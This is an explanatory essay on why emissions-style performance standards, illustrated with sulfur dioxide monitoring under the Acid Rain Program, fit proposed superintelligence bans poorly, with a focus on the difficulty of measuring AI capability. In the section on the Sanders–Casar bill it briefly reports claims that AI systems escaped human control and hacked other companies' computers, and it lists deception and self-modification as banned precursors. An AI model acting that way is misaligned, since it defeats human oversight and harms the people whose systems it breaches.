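# Why emissions-style performance standards fit a ban on superintelligence poorly

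## What are emissions performance standards, and what would a superintelligence ban forbid?

An emissions performance standard is a legal limit on how much of a pollutant a source, such as a power plant or a refinery, may release. The operator must stay under the limit but may choose how. The United States has used such standards to regulate air pollution since the early 1970s, and economists and regulators tend to think well of them.

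Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since October 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning it. Most of their proposals define it by what it can do, regardless of how it is built. This makes them similar to emissions limits, but the fit is poor because emissions limits work under conditions that a ban on superintelligence may not meet. The forbidden capability may be hard to measure, it may become dangerous only past some unknown point, and a violation may leave nobody able to enforce the law.

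### Four kinds of rule on one coal plant

When a plant burns coal that contains sulfur, most of the sulfur leaves the stack as sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and contributes to acid rain. A government that wants the plant to be cleaner or safer can write at least four kinds of rule.

- A design standard prescribes the equipment or the method. The owner must install, say, a wet limestone scrubber, which washes the gas on its way to the stack, and an inspector checks that the scrubber is there and running.
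- A performance standard limits a measured result and leaves the method to the owner. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set such a limit for large new coal-fired boilers: 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. An owner could meet it with a scrubber, or by buying low-sulfur coal.
- A management-based rule requires the owner to analyze the plant's own risks, plan for them and submit the plan to review. Many coal plants store ammonia, which they use to remove nitrogen oxides from the gas. The owner would have to work out how the tank might leak and what the staff would then do.
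- An input limit caps something that goes into the process, such as the sulfur content of the coal, the tons of coal burned in a year or the amount of ammonia in the tank.

Real regulations mix design and performance standards. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarized a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, who came to think of the two as ends of a spectrum. The US sulfur dioxide rule for new coal plants has moved along that spectrum. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to make new plants remove a percentage of their sulfur dioxide, on top of meeting the emission rate. The rule was still a number, but plants could no longer meet it by burning low-sulfur coal alone, so in practice owners had to buy scrubbers. Congress dropped the percentage requirement in 1990.

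The legal model for the American version is section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers new and modified plants. It defines a "standard of performance" as an emissions standard that reflects the degree of limitation "achievable through the application of the best system of emission reduction". The head of the EPA must find that this system "has been adequately demonstrated", and must take into account its cost, its energy needs and any effects on health and the environment other than air quality. The agency therefore studies real control equipment to learn how low emissions can go at a bearable price, then writes the resulting number, but not the equipment, into law. Section 111 generally bars the EPA from requiring a plant to use a particular technology.

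The main reason to limit emissions instead of requiring particular equipment is cost. Suppose one plant can avoid a ton of sulfur dioxide for $200 by switching coal, while another, far from the low-sulfur mines, has to spend $500 on scrubbing. A law that requires scrubbers at both plants costs $1,000 for two tons. A limit on emissions achieves the same reduction for $700, and the regulator never has to find out which plant can switch coal more cheaply. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, add that firms know their own operations better than regulators do, and that a design standard can discourage or even outlaw better methods invented later. They describe performance standards as generally accepted best practice in rulemaking. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993 and President Bush kept, directs agencies to specify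 performance objectives wherever feasible.

The evidence for this preference is thin. Several people at the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe thought performance standards were better in the vast majority of situations, but the group acknowledged that hardly anyone had compared the results of the two approaches empirically. Performance standards also have drawbacks. A small firm may prefer to be told exactly what to do because it can't afford to work out its own way of complying. And a firm that only has a target to meet may not know whether it is within the law until someone measures its performance, whereas a firm told to install a device knows it has complied once the device is in place.

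An emissions limit works as intended only if it meets three conditions. First, someone must be able to measure the output, preferably continuously, as instruments in a smokestack can. Second, harm must grow with the amount released, so that a small excess does limited damage. Third, after a violation there must still be a regulator who can fine the operator and a plant that the operator can fix. People at the 2002 workshop had already seen that the first condition can be a problem outside pollution control. Nobody can directly measure how well a nuclear plant would prevent a meltdown that has not happened, so the regulator has to rely on a prediction.

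### What the proposed bans forbid

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organized the best-known call for a ban, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

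One condition depends on what scientists agree on, and the other on what the public accepts. The first resembles the "adequately demonstrated" test in section 111, since both require someone to show that a control works before the law relies on it. But a coal plant may run with the best control available even if it still pollutes a good deal, whereas the signatories would allow no superintelligence until both conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

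The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act offers no such option. Vermont independent Senator Bernie Sanders and Texas Democratic Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The sponsors' case rests largely on recent accidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' computers.

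The Senate version, S. 5493, is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but close reading of the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes that plan.

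The Act bans developing or deploying any system that meets either part of its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, defines the first part as capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, including capabilities that someone could easily add by modifying the system. The second part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

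The bar in the first part appears to have risen between the summary and the bill, from matching humans to exceeding them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. The change matters because OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the first announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term often used for AI about as capable as a human. A ban on matching humans could arguably have covered a product that had already been released. Even the higher bar is below superintelligence in the usual sense,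 because a system could exceed humans at most tasks without exceeding them greatly or at nearly everything.

The prohibition also covers systems short of superintelligence. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Reason reads the text as barring anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors say in their press release that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is right, the Act would outlaw systems that the leading companies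 run today, which is Reason's main complaint. A supporter could answer that the list is meant to stop developers well short of the real danger, but supporters would then have to defend a ban on the precursors as well as a ban on superintelligence.

The bill would also impose a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, separate from the permanent ban. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The bill therefore uses three of the four kinds of rule. The permanent ban is based on a result, the pause is based on an input (training compute, the number of arithmetic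 operations used to train a model), and the licensing stage looks management-based, at least in its demand for plans.

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who disregarded a serious risk of violating the ban could be liable without intending to violate it.

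The British nonprofit ControlAI wrote an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill's test is whether a system could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This is close to the second half of the American definition, but it doesn't compare the system to human intelligence.

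A law banning superintelligence has to include its own definition of the term, especially since a September 2026 executive order made "Super Intelligence" the US government's name for AI in general, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported.

### A performance standard with the limit at zero

Apart from the pause and the new department, the core of the Act has the form of a performance standard. It forbids a result, a system with certain abilities, regardless of how a developer produces it, and the permitted amount is zero. Environmental law also sets some limits at zero. In 1982, the EPA forbade new coal plants to discharge any pollutants in the water that carries away their fly ash. Those plants could still generate electricity because they could handle the ash dry.

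The economic argument for performance standards depends on there being many ways to get rid of a pollutant, some cheaper than others. Sulfur dioxide is waste that no plant owner would miss, but capability is an AI developer's product. A company racing for the lead wants to sell capability above the line, and it can comply only by stopping short of that line. The developer can still choose its methods below the line, which has some value, but a ban offers no real counterpart to the saving in the $200 and $500 example.

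People in AI policy have a different reason to like outcome rules. The rules apply however a system is built. If developers find a way to get the same ability from less computing power, or add it after the main training run, a cap on training compute may not cover the system, while a ban on the ability still would. Coglianese and colleagues count this as a general strength of performance standards, which can accommodate new technology and new hazards in ways that prescriptive rules generally cannot. Drafters of restrictive agreements admit that prescriptive rules have this weakness. Scher (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, holds that the proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective.

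An outcome rule also forbids less. In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a much broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new data centers whether they served a superintelligence project or a hospital's scheduling software. When Casar presented the September bill, he said that it would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

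In exchange, the drafters give up precision. A railroad regulator can require that plants beside the track not "become a fire hazard", or that they be kept three feet away. Coglianese and colleagues use the first rule as an example of a loosely specified performance standard and the second as an example of a tightly specified one. They note that loose standards usually leave officials making qualitative judgments. "Most domains or tasks" is a loose specification. The clause about disempowering humanity is even looser, because an official would have to apply it to a system that has not yet tried to do so.

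## How does a continuously measured emission limit work?

The limits on sulfur dioxide from American power plants are among the most tightly specified in environmental law. The best example is the Acid Rain Program, a cap-and-trade program that Congress created in 1990 for plants that burn fossil fuels to run generators of more than 25 megawatts. The EPA caps the industry's total emissions and divides the cap into allowances, which owners may buy and sell. Each allowance permits one ton of sulfur dioxide. After each year ends, every owner must have an allowance for each ton the plant emitted.

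Under the Acid Rain Program, unlike under section 111, an owner can buy the right to emit more. But both kinds of limit depend on measurement, and the section 111 rules for boilers accept the same monitors. The Acid Rain Program is more demanding because owners trade the right to emit each ton. A ton from one plant has to equal a ton from any other, according to the EPA's guide to the program's monitoring rule, the *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009).

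### From the stack to the quarterly report

Every coal plant in the program must have continuous monitors, instruments in the smokestack that run whenever the plant burns fuel. One measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and another measures how many cubic feet of gas flow up the stack each hour. In a widely used design, a probe draws gas out of the stack and a pump sends it to an analyzer in a climate-controlled shelter. Clean air dilutes the sample so that water doesn't condense in the line. Other designs analyze the gas inside the stack, sometimes with a beam of light.

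Before relying on the monitors, the owner must get them certified by submitting a monitoring plan, testing the equipment and applying for approval. Regulators have 120 days to grant or refuse it. If they don't respond, equipment that passed its tests is certified by default. The owner must also name a representative who takes responsibility for the accuracy of the data.

Instruments drift, so the testing continues for as long as the plant runs.

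- Every day, the plant feeds the analyzer a gas of known concentration and compares the reading with the true value.
- Every quarter, it repeats the check at several concentrations, because an analyzer can be right at one level and wrong at another.
- Once or twice a year, testers measure the stack gas with separate equipment, following a reference method that the EPA has laid down, while the plant's own monitor is running. This can reveal errors that a cylinder of test gas can't, such as a probe in an unrepresentative part of the stack.

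If the comparison with the reference method shows that the monitor consistently reads low, the owner must adjust later readings upward. The rule has no matching correction for a monitor that reads high.

The monitor must normally produce at least one valid reading in every 15-minute period, and a computer averages the readings into an hourly figure. The owner must report every hour of operation, including start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions, when emissions may be unusually high. Four times a year, the owner sends the EPA the hourly figures, the test results and the running total of tons emitted. The EPA's software checks the file before the owner submits it, and the agency audits the data afterwards.

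The computer turns the two measurements into a weight with one multiplication:

hourly pounds = K × concentration × flow

J. J. Keller's *Appendix F to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the conversion rules, gives K as 1.660 × 10^-7 for sulfur dioxide. A cubic foot of pure sulfur dioxide weighs about 0.166 pounds at standard temperature and pressure, and K is one millionth of that weight, because the analyzer reports parts per million. If the analyzer dries its sample before measuring, the formula also needs a correction for the moisture in the stack.

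If a plant's stack gas contains 200 ppm of sulfur dioxide and flows at 100 million cubic feet an hour, the formula gives emissions of 3,320 pounds, or 1.66 tons, for that hour.

### What the plant reports when a monitor fails

The owner must still report emissions when a monitor fails. The plant may switch to a certified backup or have testers take readings with the reference method. If it does neither, the owner must fill each missing hour with a substitute value. The federal regulation *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) bases that value on the length of the gap and the monitor's availability, meaning the share of past operating hours for which the plant has valid data.

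The last column of the table below applies the rule to the plant above after its sulfur dioxide analyzer fails for 48 hours while the flow monitor keeps working. The plant actually emits about 80 tons in that time. The example assumes the plant's recent readings have a 90th percentile of 240 ppm, a 95th percentile of 260 ppm and a maximum of 300 ppm, and that the highest concentration it could produce is 2,000 ppm.

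| Availability | Short gap | Long gap | Reported for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | Over 24 hours: that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 96 tons |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | Over 8 hours: that average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 104 tons |
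| 80% to under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same | 120 tons |
| Under 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Same | 797 tons |

An owner whose monitor is reliable pays nothing extra for a short breakdown. If the monitor is often out of service, the owner may have to report ten times what the plant emitted and needs allowances for all of it. The rule is less strict if the plant can show its scrubber was working while the monitor was down. Otherwise the owner pays for the missing data, and so has a good reason to repair the monitor quickly or keep a spare.

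Substitute values can distort the public record. Reported sulfur dioxide emissions from NRG Energy's Limestone plant in East Texas rose from about 4,500 tons in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025. The company blamed a monitor breakdown and the substitution rules, and said the plant had emitted less than it reported (Reilly 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). That is only the company's account, but the rules are designed to overstate emissions rather than understate them.

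### One plant's year

Suppose the plant runs for 8,000 hours in a year with no gaps in its data, at a constant 200 ppm and a constant flow of 100 million cubic feet an hour. It emits 1.66 tons an hour, or 13,280 tons over the year. Real readings vary, so the computer would add up 8,000 different hourly figures.

The owner holds 13,000 allowances when the EPA compares them with the plant's emissions. The plant has emitted 280 tons more than the allowances cover, so the owner must pay a penalty and give up future allowances.

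The excess is only about 2 percent of the total. A sulfur dioxide monitor can generally pass its accuracy test if it comes within 10 percent of the reference method, so nobody can be certain that the plant emitted more than 13,000 tons. The law doesn't require that certainty. It specifies in advance which instrument to use and how to test it, and treats that instrument's readings as the plant's emissions.

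### The program's record

In 2022, power plants emitted 852,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, 93 percent less than in 1995, according to the EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). The EPA's *Latest Emission Comparisons & Pollution Controls* shows a further 7 percent drop between 2023 and 2024.

Reilly calculated from EPA data that coal plants' sulfur dioxide emissions then rose by 18 percent, from 597,000 tons in 2024 to about 705,000 in 2025, while coal-fired generation grew by 13 percent. If the whole jump at Limestone came from substitute values, those values would account for more than a tenth of the national increase. Coal use has since fallen. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) puts carbon dioxide from coal power at 394 million metric tons for January to July 2026, down from 440 million in the same months of 2025. Sulfur dioxide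 has probably fallen too, though it also depends on the type of coal and how well the scrubbers work.

The long decline came from cleaner plants as well as from burning less coal. Between 1995 and 2023, carbon dioxide from coal power, which roughly tracks how much coal the plants burned, fell by 58 percent, while their sulfur dioxide fell by 96 percent. The plants therefore emitted roughly 90 percent less sulfur dioxide per ton of coal. By 2023, according to the EPA's *Progress Report* (2024), plants with scrubbers or similar equipment produced 84 percent of coal-fired electricity. The Acid Rain Program accounts for only part of the decline, because later rules on pollution that crosses state lines and on toxic pollutants such as mercury also pushed owners to cut sulfur dioxide.

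The EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) shows that 100 percent of the facilities in the Acid Rain Program held enough allowances for 2022, but complying has become very cheap. In the EPA's 2024 auction, a bidder offered two cents each for 125,000 allowances that owners can first use in 2031, and the whole auction raised $5,000. At two cents, the plant in the example could have covered its extra 280 tons for $5.60. Full compliance at such low prices is weak evidence of how owners would behave if the limit were expensive to meet.

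The monitors' record is better evidence that the measurement works. The EPA reports that in 2023, more than 99 percent of the hourly data from continuous monitors were measurements that met the quality rules, and less than 1 percent were substitute values.

The federal government has been loosening other air rules for power plants. In February 2026 the EPA repealed Biden-era rules that had tightened the limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. On September 14 the EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of its greenhouse gas requirements for power plants and proposed to rescind the rest. The repealed requirements were section 111 standards, including some for coal plants that relied on carbon capture. Jones (2026), in *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits*, gives the effective date as November 16 and describes lawsuits against the repeal.

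None of this abolished the system for counting sulfur dioxide, and the missing-data rule was still in the federal regulations in mid-August 2026. But the results are now harder for the public to follow. Reilly found that the EPA had stopped its roughly quarterly updates to a spreadsheet of individual plants' emissions. Reilly had to extract the 2025 numbers from the agency's database with the help of a former employee.

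### Many sources have no continuous monitor

Even among power plants, most generating units have no continuous monitor for sulfur dioxide. In 2023, only 16.4 percent of units in the EPA's program for sulfur dioxide that crosses state lines used one, while 66.3 percent of units in the parallel annual program for nitrogen oxides continuously monitored those gases. Regulators put the expensive sulfur dioxide monitors where the pollution was, so the monitored units included every coal unit, and their monitors recorded 99 percent of the sulfur dioxide.

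The owner of a unit that burns gas or oil can usually measure the fuel instead. A meter records how much the unit burns, the owner has samples tested for sulfur, and a formula gives the emissions. This works well because the sulfur that leaves the stack came in with the fuel. Owners of units that run only when demand is high can also estimate nitrogen oxides from fuel use, but this method is rougher because these gases depend on how the fuel burns as well as on what it contains. Testers measure emissions at different rates of fuel use and plot a curve, which the owner uses to estimate each hour's emissions. The EPA requires a new test only once every five years. For some units with very low emissions, the owner can use standard emission rates and a log of operating hours.

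The Acid Rain Program also uses estimates. For a plant that joins voluntarily, the eCFR regulations base the sulfur dioxide figure for a given year on the fuel burned, a sulfur factor for that fuel and the efficiency of any controls. An error in the factor or the claimed efficiency would make the total wrong, and nobody would notice without a monitor.

Outside the power sector, regulators often have much less information about emissions. ECOS's *Permitting and Compliance Monitoring Activities for Major Programs* (2025), from an association of state environmental agencies, counts 64,864 facilities under air permitting authorities in the 2024 fiscal year. By comparison, the United States has about 210 coal-fired power plants. Regulators carried out a full compliance evaluation at 16,108 of the 64,864 facilities, or about one in four. They review whether the facility is following its rules,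 but the evaluation need not include a new measurement of stack emissions. Some sources, such as leaks spread across a large site, have no stack where a meter could be installed.

A ban on superintelligence shouldn't have to match the Acid Rain Program to count as workable, because environmental law relies on occasional tests and estimates for many sources. But those methods depend on more rigorous ones. A tester who visits a small boiler once every few years still measures a known gas, with equipment checked against a known sample.

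### Why sulfur dioxide is easy to measure

The law limits a defined quantity. Sulfur dioxide is a single chemical compound, so whether a sample contains it is a matter of fact. Suppliers can fill a cylinder with a known concentration of the gas, and a plant can check its analyzer against that cylinder every morning. The quantity also has a maximum, because no more sulfur can leave the plant than entered in the fuel. The missing-data rule depends on that maximum for its worst-case value.

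Emissions are also measured in tons, which regulators can add up across hours, plants and years, and the total measures the same thing as its parts. An owner can therefore compare 13,280 tons with 13,000 allowances, and a ton saved in Ohio can offset a ton emitted in Texas, at least in theory.

The measurement doesn't depend on the process that produces the gas. If the owner changes coal, rebuilds the boiler or installs a new kind of scrubber, a reading of 200 ppm still means the same thing, and the analyzer can take it without anyone understanding the new equipment. Sampling the gas doesn't change it, either. The owner pays for the monitor and runs it, which leaves room for cheating, but the outside tests let regulators catch some of it.

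Finally, emissions can be measured at a fixed place. Gas from the boiler has to pass through a stack before it reaches anyone outside the plant. A monitor in the stack, downstream of any scrubber, measures the combined effect of the fuel, the furnace and the pollution controls.

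## Can superintelligence be measured well enough to set a limit on it?

Sulfur dioxide is easy to measure because there is a defined quantity, a unit, a known sample for checking the instruments, and a place to put the probe. A limit on superintelligence needs counterparts to these. Researchers constantly measure AI capability, and several of their measures work well for comparing models, but enforcing a ban is harder.

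### Comparing a system with people

An emissions rule would name a measuring instrument, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compares a system with people across what Sanders and Casar call a "broad range of domains or tasks". An official has to decide which people to compare the system with, regardless of whether it has to match or exceed them. In mathematics, an average adult, a working engineer and a prize-winning mathematician set very different standards. The official also needs a list of domains and a way to decide how many are enough.

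Greg Brockman's suggestion that Astra might count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) is easy to defend with the results in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

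A company accused of breaking the law could quote the same announcement in its defense. Astra scored only 58 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 41 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. The announcement gives no human score for either test, so these results don't show whether Astra is below human level.

Later models have not ended the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is far better at some things than at others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried those two models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's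 standard for an employee. Mollick and Hong could both be right, because they apply different standards.

The choice of domains to test could by itself decide a court case. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on the domains where the strongest models will matter most. They criticize other benchmarks for choosing domains by share of the economy. Their approach makes sense for a firm that wants to follow the frontier, but a court would have to decide which list of domains the word "broad" refers to, because a model could pass on one list and fail on the other.

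The Act also covers systems that could be "easily" modified to reach the forbidden level. This closes a loophole but makes it much harder to decide where to measure. A model's score depends on the software around it, including its tools, its instructions and the way it keeps notes during a long task. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own software, which changed two settings. An evaluator applying the Act has to consider every easy change that anyone might make later. An inspector can measure a boiler's emissions at the stack because all the gas leaves through it, but a model has no single point where an evaluator could measure everything it can do.

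Nobody can directly run the Act's other test, which is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators can test some of the abilities involved, such as breaking into computers or working toward a goal for days without help, but they have no accepted rule for combining those results into an overall judgment.

### Is there one quantity to measure?

An emissions standard for sulfur dioxide limits the amount of a single compound. Intelligence, however, may be a convenient name for many abilities that don't have to increase together. If so, a limit on "how intelligent" a system is would not apply to any defined quantity.

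Recent models' scores give this objection some support. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The overall order is reversed on a different composite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2 in the comparison that OpenAI published.

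A single score isn't arbitrary, however, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Even between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68.

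But that correlation partly reflects how companies have built their models. They have usually trained larger models on more data, which improves most abilities at once. A company facing a legal limit on a composite score would have a reason to concentrate on the most valuable abilities, such as AI research, and let the others stagnate.

Environmental regulators add up emissions of methane and other greenhouse gases by converting them into tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, using estimates of how much heat each gas traps. Legislators could likewise define intelligence as a weighted sum of abilities, but they would have to choose the weights themselves, because abilities have no shared physical effect, like trapping heat, to base the weights on.

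### Benchmarks and composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the most careful attempt at a general score. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

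A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A benchmark's slope is how fast the expected score rises with capability. Epoch jointly estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the scores alone, and reports a 90 percent interval around each model's capability estimate.

Epoch sets the formula's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point on the index is a twentieth of the gap between two commercial products. A point doesn't correspond to an amount of anything, and the scale includes no human scores.

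A model's score can also change after its release, because Epoch updates the calculation as new results come in. Lee put Astra at 166, while Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 listed it at 169. This is harmless for research, since other models' scores may change too. But under a law with a limit of 167, Astra would have gone from legal to illegal without any change to the model itself. Legislators could freeze one version of the index, but then they would have to keep using its benchmarks, which soon become too easy for new models.

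Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the benchmark to distinguish them. Under the formula, the same improvement in a model raises its score less as the score nears 100 percent. ARC-AGI, an older relative of ARC-AGI-3, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Improving from 164 to 174 should raise its score only from about 98.0 to 99.8 percent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

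Sometimes a benchmark saturates much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 17.8 percent, and Astra scored 99.9 percent. A regulator who had set a limit at 50 percent would have seen one model score well below it and the next far above it, with no warning in between.

Recent scores on three of the best-known measures show how quickly models have improved. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The starting score for the index comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the starting score for the exam comes from the 2025 paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced it. The latest index score comes from Epoch's November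 newsletter, and the latest scores on the other two measures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier result | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 174 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent at release, October 2025) | 41.3% |

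GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index. Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores comes from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety improved when it tested a later group of models.

Epoch deals with saturation by adding harder benchmarks, which has worked so far. But it gives a model a score only if at least four of the model's benchmark results fall between 10 and 90 percent, after an adjustment for guessing. A system that scored above 90 percent on almost every benchmark would get no score until someone wrote harder tests, which is a problem if the score is meant to detect superintelligence.

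Measurement gets harder above human level, which is where superintelligence in the usual sense lies. The Remote Labor Index reaches its maximum of 100 percent when judges accept every project as at least equal to the professional's, so a system slightly better than the professionals and one vastly better would get the same score. Humanity's Last Exam depends on experts who know the right answers. Mathematics is a partial exception, because people can check a proof they couldn't have found. But hardly anyone could grade a much more capable system's plan for reorganizing an economy, because they might be unable to tell a brilliant plan from a merely persuasive one.

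Epoch AI doesn't present the index as a regulatory tool, and it calls the underlying research "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, some of the index's inputs are scores that developers reported themselves, although most of those come from older tests.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids several of these problems because it requires no exam questions, human judges or choice of professions. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a developer trains a model to predict an enormous body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and that we should therefore track progress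 in prediction.

Pretraining loss is the model's average error at prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester shows the model some text, notes the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

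perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 0.77. The perplexity is 2.15, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It measured the loss on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematics problems. That means perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14, and the typical probability that a model gave to the correct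 token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

Those are small changes for such a large difference in ability. Nobody could have worked out from the formula that a model would start doing original mathematics at 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this point about the whole curve, saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

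The curve has also become steeper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

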